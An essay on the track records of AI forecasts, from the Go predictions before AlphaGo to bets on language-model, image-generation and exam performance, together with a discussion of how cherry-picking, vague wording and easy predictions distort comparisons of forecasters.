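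Coulom guessed a date about eight years too late. He did so reluctantly and with a "maybe", so a fair scorer would not treat it as a confident forecast. The methods also changed a few months after the interview. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, Go programmers began to consider deep neural networks late in 2014.

### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

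In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, and won all five formal games. Google kept the result quiet until January 2016. *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?* (Oremus, 2016) explained that the program used one neural network to pick a few promising moves and another to judge which of them led to good positions. It combined these with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations at random instead of examining them all.

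After the news, the forecast that a program would beat a professional immediately rose from 30% to 90% on Metaculus, a forecasting website, according to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). The 30% was less pessimistic than it looks, because the question covered only 2016. In Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016), Stuart Russell, the computer scientist and AI-risk advocate, was unwilling to predict that humans would stay ahead.

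Go players were slower to change their minds. In a poll on an online forum that month, 71% expected Lee Sedol, one of the greatest living players, to beat AlphaGo in their coming match, and 19% expected AlphaGo to win. A later thread, *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China* (pookpooi, 2017), repeats the figures, and one voter there pointed out that they had known very little about the program. Lee was confident too. But on the eve of the match, the forecasting sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open both put AlphaGo's chances at about 65%.

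AlphaGo won by four games to one in March 2016, as Science News' *Year in review* (2016) reported. A forecast of 65% gives a Brier score of about 0.12, so the two sites did fairly well. They had an advantage over Coulom and the audience of 2012 because they knew about Fan Hui.

### The forecasts that were close

Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, got the date right nine years in advance. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years". This is slightly weaker than predicting that someone would build one, though he added that he wouldn't bet against it.

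Hsu began with Herbert Simon's forecast about chess, which came true thirty years late. Thompson took the history of computer chess as a warning against predicting early dates. Hsu drew a different lesson from it. For decades, chess experts had insisted that programs must imitate human thought, and then programs that relied on fast calculation beat them. He saw Go programmers making the same mistake. He estimated that new chips could search a million times as fast as Deep Blue, and that shortcuts would let a program skip most of the possible moves.

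Hsu wanted to adapt Deep Blue's style of search and thought Monte Carlo techniques would not play a significant role, but the program that succeeded, AlphaGo, relied on them. He was right that computing power would matter. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program had used. He gets full credit for the date under a scoring rule, but someone deciding whether to trust his next forecast would want to know that part of his reasoning was wrong.

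Other people had rejected Coulom's date before AlphaGo's success became public. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote soon after the Fan Hui match that he and others had said on Twitter and elsewhere that Coulom was too pessimistic. In early 2015, Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Game-AI specialists at a meeting around the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

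Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion about Go, and thought the claim that everyone was surprised rested on cherry-picked remarks. He also chose his own examples after the fact, so his account can't show what most experts believed, but it does show that not all the forecasts were late.

DeepMind's concerted effort may explain much of Coulom's error. One person apparently wrote Zen, among the strongest Go programs before AlphaGo, while DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on its project. Ten years might have been a sensible guess if the level of effort had stayed the same. Levy gave a similar explanation for his own wrong forecast, saying he had not allowed for Hassabis deciding to take on Go.

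### The trend that pointed to 2017

Simple arithmetic could have done better than most of the experts. Strong amateurs hold ranks called dan, and one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone. In June 2012, the month of the Turing celebration, Zen held a rank of 5 dan on a popular Go server. Go programs had gained about one stone a year for decades, and the best human players were less than five stones above Zen. At that rate the gap would close in about five years:

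2012 + (5 stones ÷ 1 stone a year) = 2017

Differences between rating systems add an error of one or two stones, which corresponds to one or two years. AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Grace takes 2017 as a reasonable date for AI surpassing the best human players in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

This calculation was made after the event, when it is easy to find a measure that makes the past look predictable. Yudkowsky raised that objection in a 2021 discussion with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He said going from a 5-dan amateur to a top professional in four years was an enormous leap, and he doubted that the programs of 2012 were really as strong as their rank implied. Christiano replied that his graph of the trend dated from 2014. The Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had also extended the trend in 2011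 and predicted 2015, one year too early.

The trend was harder to read at the time than the formula suggests, because progress slowed for a few years after 2012. Zen had already beaten a leading professional with a four-stone handicap in March 2012, and four stones was still the usual handicap when Coulom spoke in 2014. Even so, closing a four-stone gap at one stone a year from 2014 gives 2018, well before his date of about 2024. The trend also underestimated later progress. By Christiano's own estimate, the version of AlphaGo that followed the Lee match and taught itself the game was about ten years ahead of the trend.

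### Whose mistake it was

The dated forecasts make a more mixed list than the story about "experts" suggests.

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Date for beating the best players | Compared with 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist | perhaps 2097 or later | at least 81 years late |
| 1990s onward | David Levy, chess player and games expert | about 2035 | 19 years late |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, chess-computer engineer | possible by 2017 | right |
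| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2015 | 1 year early |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | about 2024 | 8 years late |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | about 2024 | 8 years late |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, game-AI researcher | 2020 at the latest | right |

Bostrom is the surprising name here, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did more than almost any other to spread the case that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He wrote that Go programs were improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if this continued. He used the same rate of progress as the calculation that gives 2017, but assumed the gap between programs and the top players was about twice as large. He may have counted each professional rank as equal to an amateur one, which would overstate the gap because professional ranks are much closer together.

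AlphaGo surprised Yudkowsky as well. He recalled that superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, had given it a 20% chance of beating Lee, and that he had bet the same way. Others pointed out that public forecasting sites had given it 65%, and he replied that he had meant superforecasters specifically. When the Fan Hui news broke, he called it a sign that little time might be left before much more powerful AI, something he had never thought about Deep Blue.

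If the Go forecasts count against the people who made them, they count equally against Bostrom and Coulom, who gave the same date. People who doubted computers' ability at Go made the mistake, and at least two prominent AI-risk advocates shared some of their doubts. Hardly anyone else on the list was talking about AI risk. To count the mistake against risk skeptics, a critic would have to find people who expected Go to take decades and who now call the danger very small.

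Failing that, the critic could show that a risk skeptic's argument repeats the old reasoning. Hut judged future programs by the weakness of current ones, and Levy assumed that a machine could not learn what experts could not explain. Someone who dismisses the danger because today's systems are too clumsy to threaten anyone reasons much as Hut did, and Hut's mistake is a fair warning to them. That mistake isn't relevant to a skeptic who expects very capable machines soon and thinks people will be able to control them.

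## Predictions about what language models could not do

A language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Some critics of language models published the exact questions that a program had got wrong, so anyone can give those questions to a newer model and see whether it does better. This makes the critics' claims easier to check than most forecasts about Go. Most of these claims came from capability skeptics and were about what the programs could do, not whether they were dangerous.

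### Marcus's lists

In January 2020 Gary Marcus published a list of simple text prompts that GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, continued incorrectly. In its continuations, two trophies on a table plus another made five, a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English, and a broken water bottle had a few drops of beer left in it. Marcus called GPT-2 "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches".

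GPT-3 came out later that year and solved many of these problems. In August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published new ones in MIT Technology Review. In one, a thirsty person with a cold has a glass of cranberry juice mixed with a teaspoon of grape juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer due in court finds that their suit is stained, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the lawyer wear a bathing suit.

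In June 2022, Scott Alexander gave prompts from both lists to a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. He judged that the new model correctly answered between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict one is. It scored four and a half out of six on the prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. It now answered that there were three trophies on the table and that the juice was harmless. Alexander expected bigger models to keep fixing each new set of mistakes within a year or two.

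Davis pointed out that Alexander had tried only the prompts that the old version got wrong, so he could not notice any that the new version did worse on. Suppose a model answers half of all such prompts correctly, more or less at random. Someone who retests only its failures will see it pass about half of them, even if the model hasn't changed. Davis tried the full set of questions from the 2020 article and found a much smaller improvement, with some answers worse than before.

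The objection weakens Alexander's count, but language models kept improving. GPT-4, released in 2023, could answer most of the questions on the GPT-3 list. In early 2025 Marcus reported new errors from the free version of ChatGPT, which left several states out of a table that was supposed to include all 50 American states. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, was already available to paying users and listed all 50 when given the same request.

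### What the failures were supposed to show

GPT-2 did fail at these tasks in January 2020. That report was about one program, and it is still true even though there was a better program in 2022. People who list such reports as failed predictions are counting true statements as mistakes.

Saying that bigger models of the same kind will keep failing at a task is a forecast. Later models have often refuted such forecasts that named the task. Yann LeCun gave a well-known example in 2022. He thought a model trained only on text would never learn, however big it became, that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it, because this was too obvious for anyone to write down. Chatbots soon answered correctly when asked what happens to the object. LeCun's example was on the internet by then, but the models also handled variations on it.

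Marcus was usually more careful than this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*, he objected when Alexander described him as thinking that GPT's performance "proves" something about the whole approach. But he did argue that making models bigger would not be enough, and at the start of 2025 he wrote that events appeared to have confirmed his 2022 prediction that "pure scaling" would eventually start to run out. Whether he was right depends partly on what counts as the same method. Models like o1 are still language models, but they get a lot of extra training by trial and error on problems. People who see them as a continuation of GPT-3 will say that the method overcame the failures, while those who see the extra training as a new method will say that size alone did not. A forecast that specified which changes were allowed would have avoided this dispute.

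Another claim is that the models do not really understand anything, whatever they answer. In his 2022 reply to Alexander, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but saw "zero qualitative change". He thought the newer models had only absorbed more data about how people string words together and still had no model of the world.

Alexander accepted that fixing particular mistakes could not settle this. ELIZA, an early chatbot, would say "Hello" back to a user who said it in the middle of a long conversation, and programmers could correct that without making ELIZA intelligent. Even so, he suspected that understanding was only matching deeper patterns. LeCun, who is critical of language models, took a similar view when an interviewer raised the "just statistics" criticism in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. He called such discussions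 "kind of pointless" and said that intelligence might well be a particular kind of statistics.

In the same interview, LeCun said that the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. Like "real understanding", this is hard to score, because he did not name a test that a cat would pass and a program would fail. In a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the host said in his introduction that LeCun believed the current type of language model was not the way to superhuman intelligence. That claim is easier to check, although nobody can show it is wrong until somebody builds a superhuman system.

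### Whether the models became reliable

Marcus's main defense is that his individual examples never mattered much. He and Davis had claimed that language models reasoned unreliably about the physical and social world, and he wrote in 2022 that this was as true as ever. The examples were also less polished than they might have been, because OpenAI never gave them the access it had promised and they had to test GPT-3 with about 150 prompts through someone else's account.

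He offered Alexander a bet on the next model. Given unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. This would have been a safe bet even on a very good model. If a model fails a fraction *f* of prompts, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a model fails only 2% of the time, a tester who tries it a hundred times has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure, and a determined tester will try it thousands of times. Predicting that a model will still make mistakes therefore gives little information about how good it will be. A forecast of the failure rate would have been much more informative.

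In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, all built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The best five models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question.

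This partly supports Marcus's claim. A person who finds the questions easy would not expect to get one in seven of them wrong when they were reworded. But the researchers had chosen questions that models were likely to miss, so the failure rate on ordinary questions should be lower. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, whereas Marcus's 2020 lists were all text. It is still fair to call the best models "not fully reliable", but "zero qualitative change", which was a defensible view of GPT-3 in 2022, is very hard to defend now.

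### Alexander's bet on pictures

Bets avoid many of these problems because both sides agree on the test, deadline and stakes in advance. Alexander's best-known bet began with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that drew pictures from written descriptions but often mixed up the details. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research". A reader, Vitor, replied that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a human-level AI.

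They bet $100 in June 2022 on a test with five prompts, one of which was for a stained-glass scene of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. On June 1, 2025, the best image program would generate ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one of the pictures was right in every detail. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

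Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* traces the scores:

| Date | Best result from | Prompts drawn correctly | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | models available when the bet began | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | evaluators at Surge, a data-labeling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge's founder, Edwin Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
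| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won a three-year bet in three months. He had judged that Imagen drew three of the prompts correctly. Readers protested, and Surge's evaluators accepted only one, partly because the llama had no clear bell on its tail and a basketball that was supposed to be red was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew the claim. He had badly wanted the pictures to be right and had overlooked mistakes that the neutral evaluators saw.

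Vitor lost and conceded, but he complained about how Alexander had behaved. Alexander apologized in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, where he admitted that he had slightly shifted the terms to suit the models' limitations and had published his claims of victory without consulting Vitor.

The bet counts clearly against Vitor's forecast, but it also shows that Alexander expected progress too soon. The "few months" turned out to be almost three years, and DALL-E 3, which he had guessed would solve all of these problems, got two of the five prompts right. He was right about the direction of progress, and he won because the bet gave him far more time than he had thought he needed.

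In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won their bet but disputed that AI had mastered "compositionality", the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He suspected that GPT-4o did well on the bet's prompts because they had been on the internet for three years and might be in its training data.

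Memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a red basketball rests on a scientist's blue frisbee, which is about as complicated as the prompts in the bet. But Alexander had also found a prompt with a fox, a newspaper, a basketball, a raven and a key that GPT-4o could not get right. The program could now handle a few parts at once but still made mistakes with many. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

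### Caplan's bets

ChatGPT had scored a D on the economist Bryan Caplan's midterm exam in labor economics. In January 2023, Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the AI research group Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of six of Caplan's exams by January 30, 2029. Caplan had won 24 public bets in a row before this one, according to Barnett in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

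In *AI Bet!*, Caplan explained that he relied on base rates, meaning how often things of a certain kind happen. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and he saw no reason to treat AI as an exception. One reader pointed out that someone who always reasons this way will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world.

The same point applies to Caplan's winning streak. Someone with no special insight who always bets that nothing dramatic will happen, and is right 95% of the time, has about a 29% chance (0.95²⁴) of winning 24 independent bets in a row. Such a perfect record would be fairly common and would be no guide to the rare case in which something dramatic does happen.

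OpenAI released GPT-4 two months after the bet. It scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, where 60 was enough for an A, and would have had the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote that "Base rates have clearly failed me" in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. To rule out that GPT-4 had seen his answers online, he gave it an exam for a new course. It got the top score, and Caplan called it "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

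Caplan said he would have expected an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams had an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As would be 7 in 64, or 11%. After GPT-4's first A, he put his own chance of winning the bet at 10% to 15%, so his estimate that Barnett would win had risen from roughly 11% to at least 85%. The 11% is a rough reconstruction, because an AI that does well on one exam will probably do well on the others, but the increase shows how surprised he was. He did not concede, because he might still win by luck. In early 2025, a prediction market on the bet gave him a 7% chance of winning.

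Barnett had recently been on the losing side of a similar bet. In 2022 he and another researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, read a claim that AI had a better than 30% chance of reaching "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. They thought this was strongly overstated and offered to bet against it in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. The bet was about milestones such as scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so it could test the claim about capability but not the claim about danger.

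Two people accepted the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, both before the deadline. One of them said that his AI timelines "were simply too long" and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. If he had extended the existing trends, he would have seen that he was likely to lose unless progress slowed a great deal.

Caplan still expects AI to change the world slowly. In another bet, with the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, he wagered that AI will not have a dramatic effect on the world economy by the end of 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. An A in economics does not refute this, because a program can pass exams without changing how much the world produces.

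Caplan (2017) also made a bet with Yudkowsky, whose fear that AI would soon end the world he called "fanciful". Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan had to pay first because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world had ended.

These terms are weak evidence of what Caplan or Yudkowsky believes. If the world survives, Yudkowsky will have borrowed $100 for 13 years at about 5.5% interest a year above inflation. Someone who thought the risk was 10% might accept those terms just to get the money early. But the two bets together give Caplan a clear record as both a capability skeptic and a risk skeptic, which few people have. His forecast about exams failed because he assumed AI would turn out like most new technologies. If he dismisses the danger for the same reason, the failed forecast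 is a reason to trust his dismissal less.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus made his most ambitious bet with Miles Brundage, the policy researcher who had thought the forecasts about Go too pessimistic. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks on December 30, 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film and explain its plot, characters and jokes
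- do much the same with a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
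- turn mathematical proofs written for people into a form that a computer can check

The system must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human help. A panel of judges decides, and a system built for just one task does not count.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage should therefore accept only if he is at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000), while Marcus comes out ahead on average if he has even a 10% chance. Readers can infer a lot about Brundage's confidence from these odds but almost nothing about Marcus's, as both men warned. Both promised to donate their full amounts whoever won, so the bet decides only which charities get the money. In January 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*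 gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

The bet is still open, and that forecast is out of date. Progress has been most striking on the discovery task. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, that one of its models had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is. Many results in computer science depended on that assumption. There is no Nobel Prize for computer science, so the judges would have to decide whether the discovery is "Nobel-caliber".

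AI has also made great progress with computer-checked proofs. In November the community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic had found with the company's AI. The bet instead requires AI to translate existing papers from several areas of mathematics and get 20 out of 20 right. If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, AI will have to succeed at all eight of the other tasks for Brundage to win.

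Another skeptic's *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecast that AI would still have generated no important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027, "except by accident". The result of October 2026 refuted this more than a year before that deadline, unless one excludes theoretical computer science. One of the writers of *AI 2027* had commented that he agreed with this forecast in the typical case, so at least one prominent AI-risk advocate made the same mistake.

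### Where skeptics were right

At the start of 2025 Marcus published 25 predictions for the year. He was highly confident that nobody would build AGI that year, contrary to Elon Musk's guess, and he was right. He was also right that AI would not replace a tenth of the workforce and that driverless cars would be confined to a modest number of cities. Companies had made aggressive promises about driverless cars since about 2017, and skeptics had been right to doubt them for years.

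Marcus deserves full credit for these forecasts, but some people who expected faster progress, such as Kokotajlo and Lifland, also thought AGI would probably come after 2025. Under the rule that rewards forecasters for the probability they gave to what happened, Marcus gains a lot of weight relative to Musk but much less relative to Kokotajlo and Lifland.

In December 2022, Marcus predicted that people would soon start to die in cases linked to chatbots, and he counts a death in 2023 as confirmation. He also warned that month about a flood of AI-generated misinformation, which by his own account spread but did less damage than he had feared. He admits that he was "flat out wrong" about investors, who kept giving OpenAI money at ever higher valuations. Critics dispute some of the other grades he gave himself for 2024.

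### Changes of mind in 2026

At the end of 2025, skeptics seemed to be winning the argument about how fast AI would advance. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) described "Imminent AGI" as out of fashion and quoted Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who wrote that "timelines keep expanding". Several well-known researchers were saying that scaling had reached its limits. But Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, had observed that a "short" timeline used to mean decades, whereas some people now called even ten years long.

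Events in 2026 led some people to expect superhuman AI sooner. Earlier in the year the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics. That month, Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Both revisions concerned when such AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be.

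Ege Erdil, who founded the company Mechanize with Barnett and others to automate work, was not persuaded. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He put the chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%. His Brier score will be 0.04 if that does not happen and 0.64 if it does. A capability skeptic who had called it impossible would score 1 if it happened.

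## How the choice of examples biases a comparison

David Levy, Gary Marcus and Bryan Caplan have each made some forecasts that came true and some that failed. A partisan can make any of them look wise or foolish by choosing which forecasts to mention, without saying anything false.

Suppose Carmen warns that AI is dangerous and Dev thinks the danger is tiny. Each has made 100 equally difficult predictions about AI and got 70 right. Dev's supporters publish ten of Carmen's misses and ten of Dev's hits. Every item is accurate, but a reader who knows nothing else will think Carmen is always wrong and Dev always right. Carmen's supporters could create the opposite impression from the same two records.

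The reader wrongly treats the ten examples as typical. If ten of Carmen's predictions were drawn at random, the chance that all would be misses is about 1 in 576,000. The chance that ten drawn from Dev's record would all be hits is about 1 in 44.

The mistake can be very large. Suppose the reader starts with even odds on whether Carmen is a good forecaster, who is right 70% of the time, or a poor one, who is right 30% of the time. Ten misses in ten random examples are

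(0.7 ÷ 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800

times as likely to come from the poor forecaster, so the reader would become almost sure that Carmen is one. But Dev's supporters searched 100 predictions for misses. They were practically certain to find ten whether Carmen was good or poor, so the fact that they found ten is no evidence either way. Even a forecaster who is right 90% of the time has about a 55% chance of making at least ten mistakes in 100 predictions.

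Readers can't learn anything about accuracy from a list of misses or hits unless they know how many predictions the list was drawn from. In the 2022 review of futurists, Luu points out that someone who gets 20 of 500 predictions right is only 4% accurate, but can advertise those 20 and pass for a great forecaster.

### Showing only the misses

Garfinkel called his examples of Yudkowsky's forecasts "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would surely give a more positive impression. He thought hand-picking examples was normally bad practice, but acceptable when the forecaster, like Yudkowsky, is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successful predictions.

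This defense depends on what the audience already knows. People who had heard about Yudkowsky's successes got a more balanced picture by reading about his failures. A newcomer who knows him only from Garfinkel's list is in the same position as the reader who sees ten of Carmen's misses. The list is enough to refute the view that Yudkowsky's forecasts are reliably right, and Garfinkel claimed little more than that when he called the record "at best fairly mixed". But the list can't show that Yudkowsky is less accurate than other people, because Garfinkel did not search their writings for misses in the same way.

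### Making few predictions, or only safe ones

People can also keep a clean record by saying very little. Richard Ngo argued in his reply to Garfinkel that if nobody could write an essay like Garfinkel's about a thinker, it is almost always because that thinker never made any big claims.

Ngo is right that counting misses favors people who make few or no predictions. Someone who made three predictions and got one wrong has one miss to Carmen's 30, although a slightly larger share of Carmen's predictions were right. Similarly, a risk skeptic who first wrote about AI in 2023 cannot have made a bad forecast in 2010. In fairness, that empty record should neither raise nor lower the weight given to the skeptic's views.

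But Ngo's argument does not excuse overconfidence. A pioneer can put forward a bold idea and give it a 30% chance.

Ngo also worried that track records favor people who adjust their views toward what everybody else thinks before publishing them. These people will make fewer embarrassing mistakes than those who publish the view they reached by their own reasoning. If readers defer to them because of their better record, the readers are relying on people who themselves deferred to others, and the people who supplied the original ideas lose influence.

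Choosing easy questions has a similar effect. Luu reported that Caplan had won 23 out of 23 bets at the time of the review, mostly by taking the safe side when other people made rash claims. He also had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, and he won by a month.

Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for a list of predictions from 2004, but thought Yegge's general picture of the future was quite accurate. Comparing this 50% with the other man's 100% would mostly show that the two had answered different kinds of question.

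### Vague wording

In March 2022 Marcus published "Deep learning is hitting a wall". In Fortune (2025), he said it was where he first raised his concern that the gains from making models bigger could not last. Elsewhere he admitted that he had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, might work, but he thought the article was "bang on" in most other respects. Many of his critics consider it his worst forecast. "A wall" might mean that progress would stop, that size alone would bring smaller gains, or that the models would stay unreliable. Progress clearly did not stop, but Marcus has a reasonable case on the other two readings.

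Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where AI-risk advocates publish much of their work, tried a way to test vague predictions. Marcus had claimed that all seven of his predictions for 2024 came true and asked Habryka for a critique. Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction and judged which version fitted the year better. He gave one point for a true prediction, none for a false one and a fraction for anything in between.

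| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 | he counted more than 20, from over ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | models that reason at length before answering were a huge advance |
| Price wars | 1 | companies competed hard on price |
| Very little lasting advantage for any company | 0.8 | competition was strong, but the leading companies stayed the same |
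| No robust solution to hallucinations (invented facts) | 1 | plainly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | businesses were adopting AI faster than almost any earlier technology |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | the chipmaker Nvidia and others made enormous profits |

The total was 3.25 out of 7. Habryka would have accepted 4 but thought that 5 would be "seriously stretching things".

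Marcus called this "incredibly uncharitable". He objected most to getting no points for the second prediction, because he had named GPT-5 as his yardstick when most people expected it soon, and OpenAI did not release it in 2024. Evidence from the time supports him, since one prediction market in January 2024 gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would appear by the end of the year. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.58. But Marcus had also predicted "no massive advance", and the reasoning models released in 2024 were one, so half a point would be fairer than zero or a full point.

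The test also leaves the grader a lot of freedom, because a vague prediction has more than one opposite. Habryka took the opposite of "modest lasting corporate adoption" to be adoption that was either close to zero or among the fastest in American history. He chose the second because every corporation seemed to be trying to put AI into its products. Marcus replied that trying something out is not adopting it, and several readers agreed. Habryka also conceded that "modest" might describe how lasting the adoption was rather than how widespread, which would make the prediction harder to call false.

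A reader of an early assessment of Kurzweil's predictions suggested a more careful test, in which one group of raters would see the original predictions and another would see their opposites, without either group knowing who wrote them. If 70% of the first group called a prediction true and 60% of the second group called its opposite true, the total would be 130%, and the wording must be loose enough for people to find whatever they expect. The reader expected totals over 100% because experiments with horoscopes have had similar results.

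### Padding a score with certainties

A precise scoring rule does not help if the list is full of things everybody knew would happen. Suppose a forecaster makes ten bold predictions at 95% confidence and eight of them fail. Their average Brier score is about 0.72, which is very poor. The forecaster then adds 190 predictions at 99% confidence, such as that a big company will still exist next month, and all of them come true. The average over all 200 falls to about 0.04, which looks excellent. Luu also notes that enough near-certain predictions could outweigh any number of failures without giving anyone a reason to believe the forecaster's next bold claim.

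Comparing people on the same questions removes most of this problem, because neither forecaster gains on the other from a certainty that both predicted.

### Three attempts to grade a whole record

Luu decided to check Ed Zitron's record after seeing a screenshot of a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's failed predictions. The post came from r/accelerate, a forum for enthusiasts of rapid AI progress, and Luu suspected its writer might have picked the worst examples. To get a less biased list, Luu asked ChatGPT to find Zitron's predictions without favoring right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu dropped predictions that nobody could check or that were almost bound to come true, and corrected some cases where ChatGPT had misread the text.

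By this method, Zitron's predictions and reasoning were generally wrong. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% to $201 billion in 2025. He said that someone at Google deserved to lose their job for forecasting that its AI model Gemini would reach 500 million users, and it then reached 750 million. These forecasts concern business and AI progress, so they count against Zitron as a capability skeptic and industry critic, but they do not test anyone's view of whether AI is dangerous.

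Luu also found a mistake in the Reddit post, which said Zitron had wrongly predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu couldn't tell whether the mistake was honest, and thought most of the post's other examples were fair. But Luu did not count this prediction as a success either, because a company that spends more than it earns nearly always has to do one or the other. That decision is reasonable, though it shows how much a forecaster's record depends on the grader's choices, such as whether to count easy predictions.

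One person graded the predictions, and Luu warns that the article almost certainly contains errors, partly because reading so much bad reasoning makes it hard to stay careful. After publication, a reader pointed out that Luu had mistaken a remark about GPT-4.5 for one about GPT-5, and Luu corrected the error.

A much larger project, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (Goldblatt, 2026), was more favorable to Marcus. Goldblatt took 2,218 claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on his newsletter since May 2022, and Claude and ChatGPT scored them against the evidence available on March 2, 2026. More of the checkable claims were right than wrong, and Marcus did best when he pointed to a specific technical fault.

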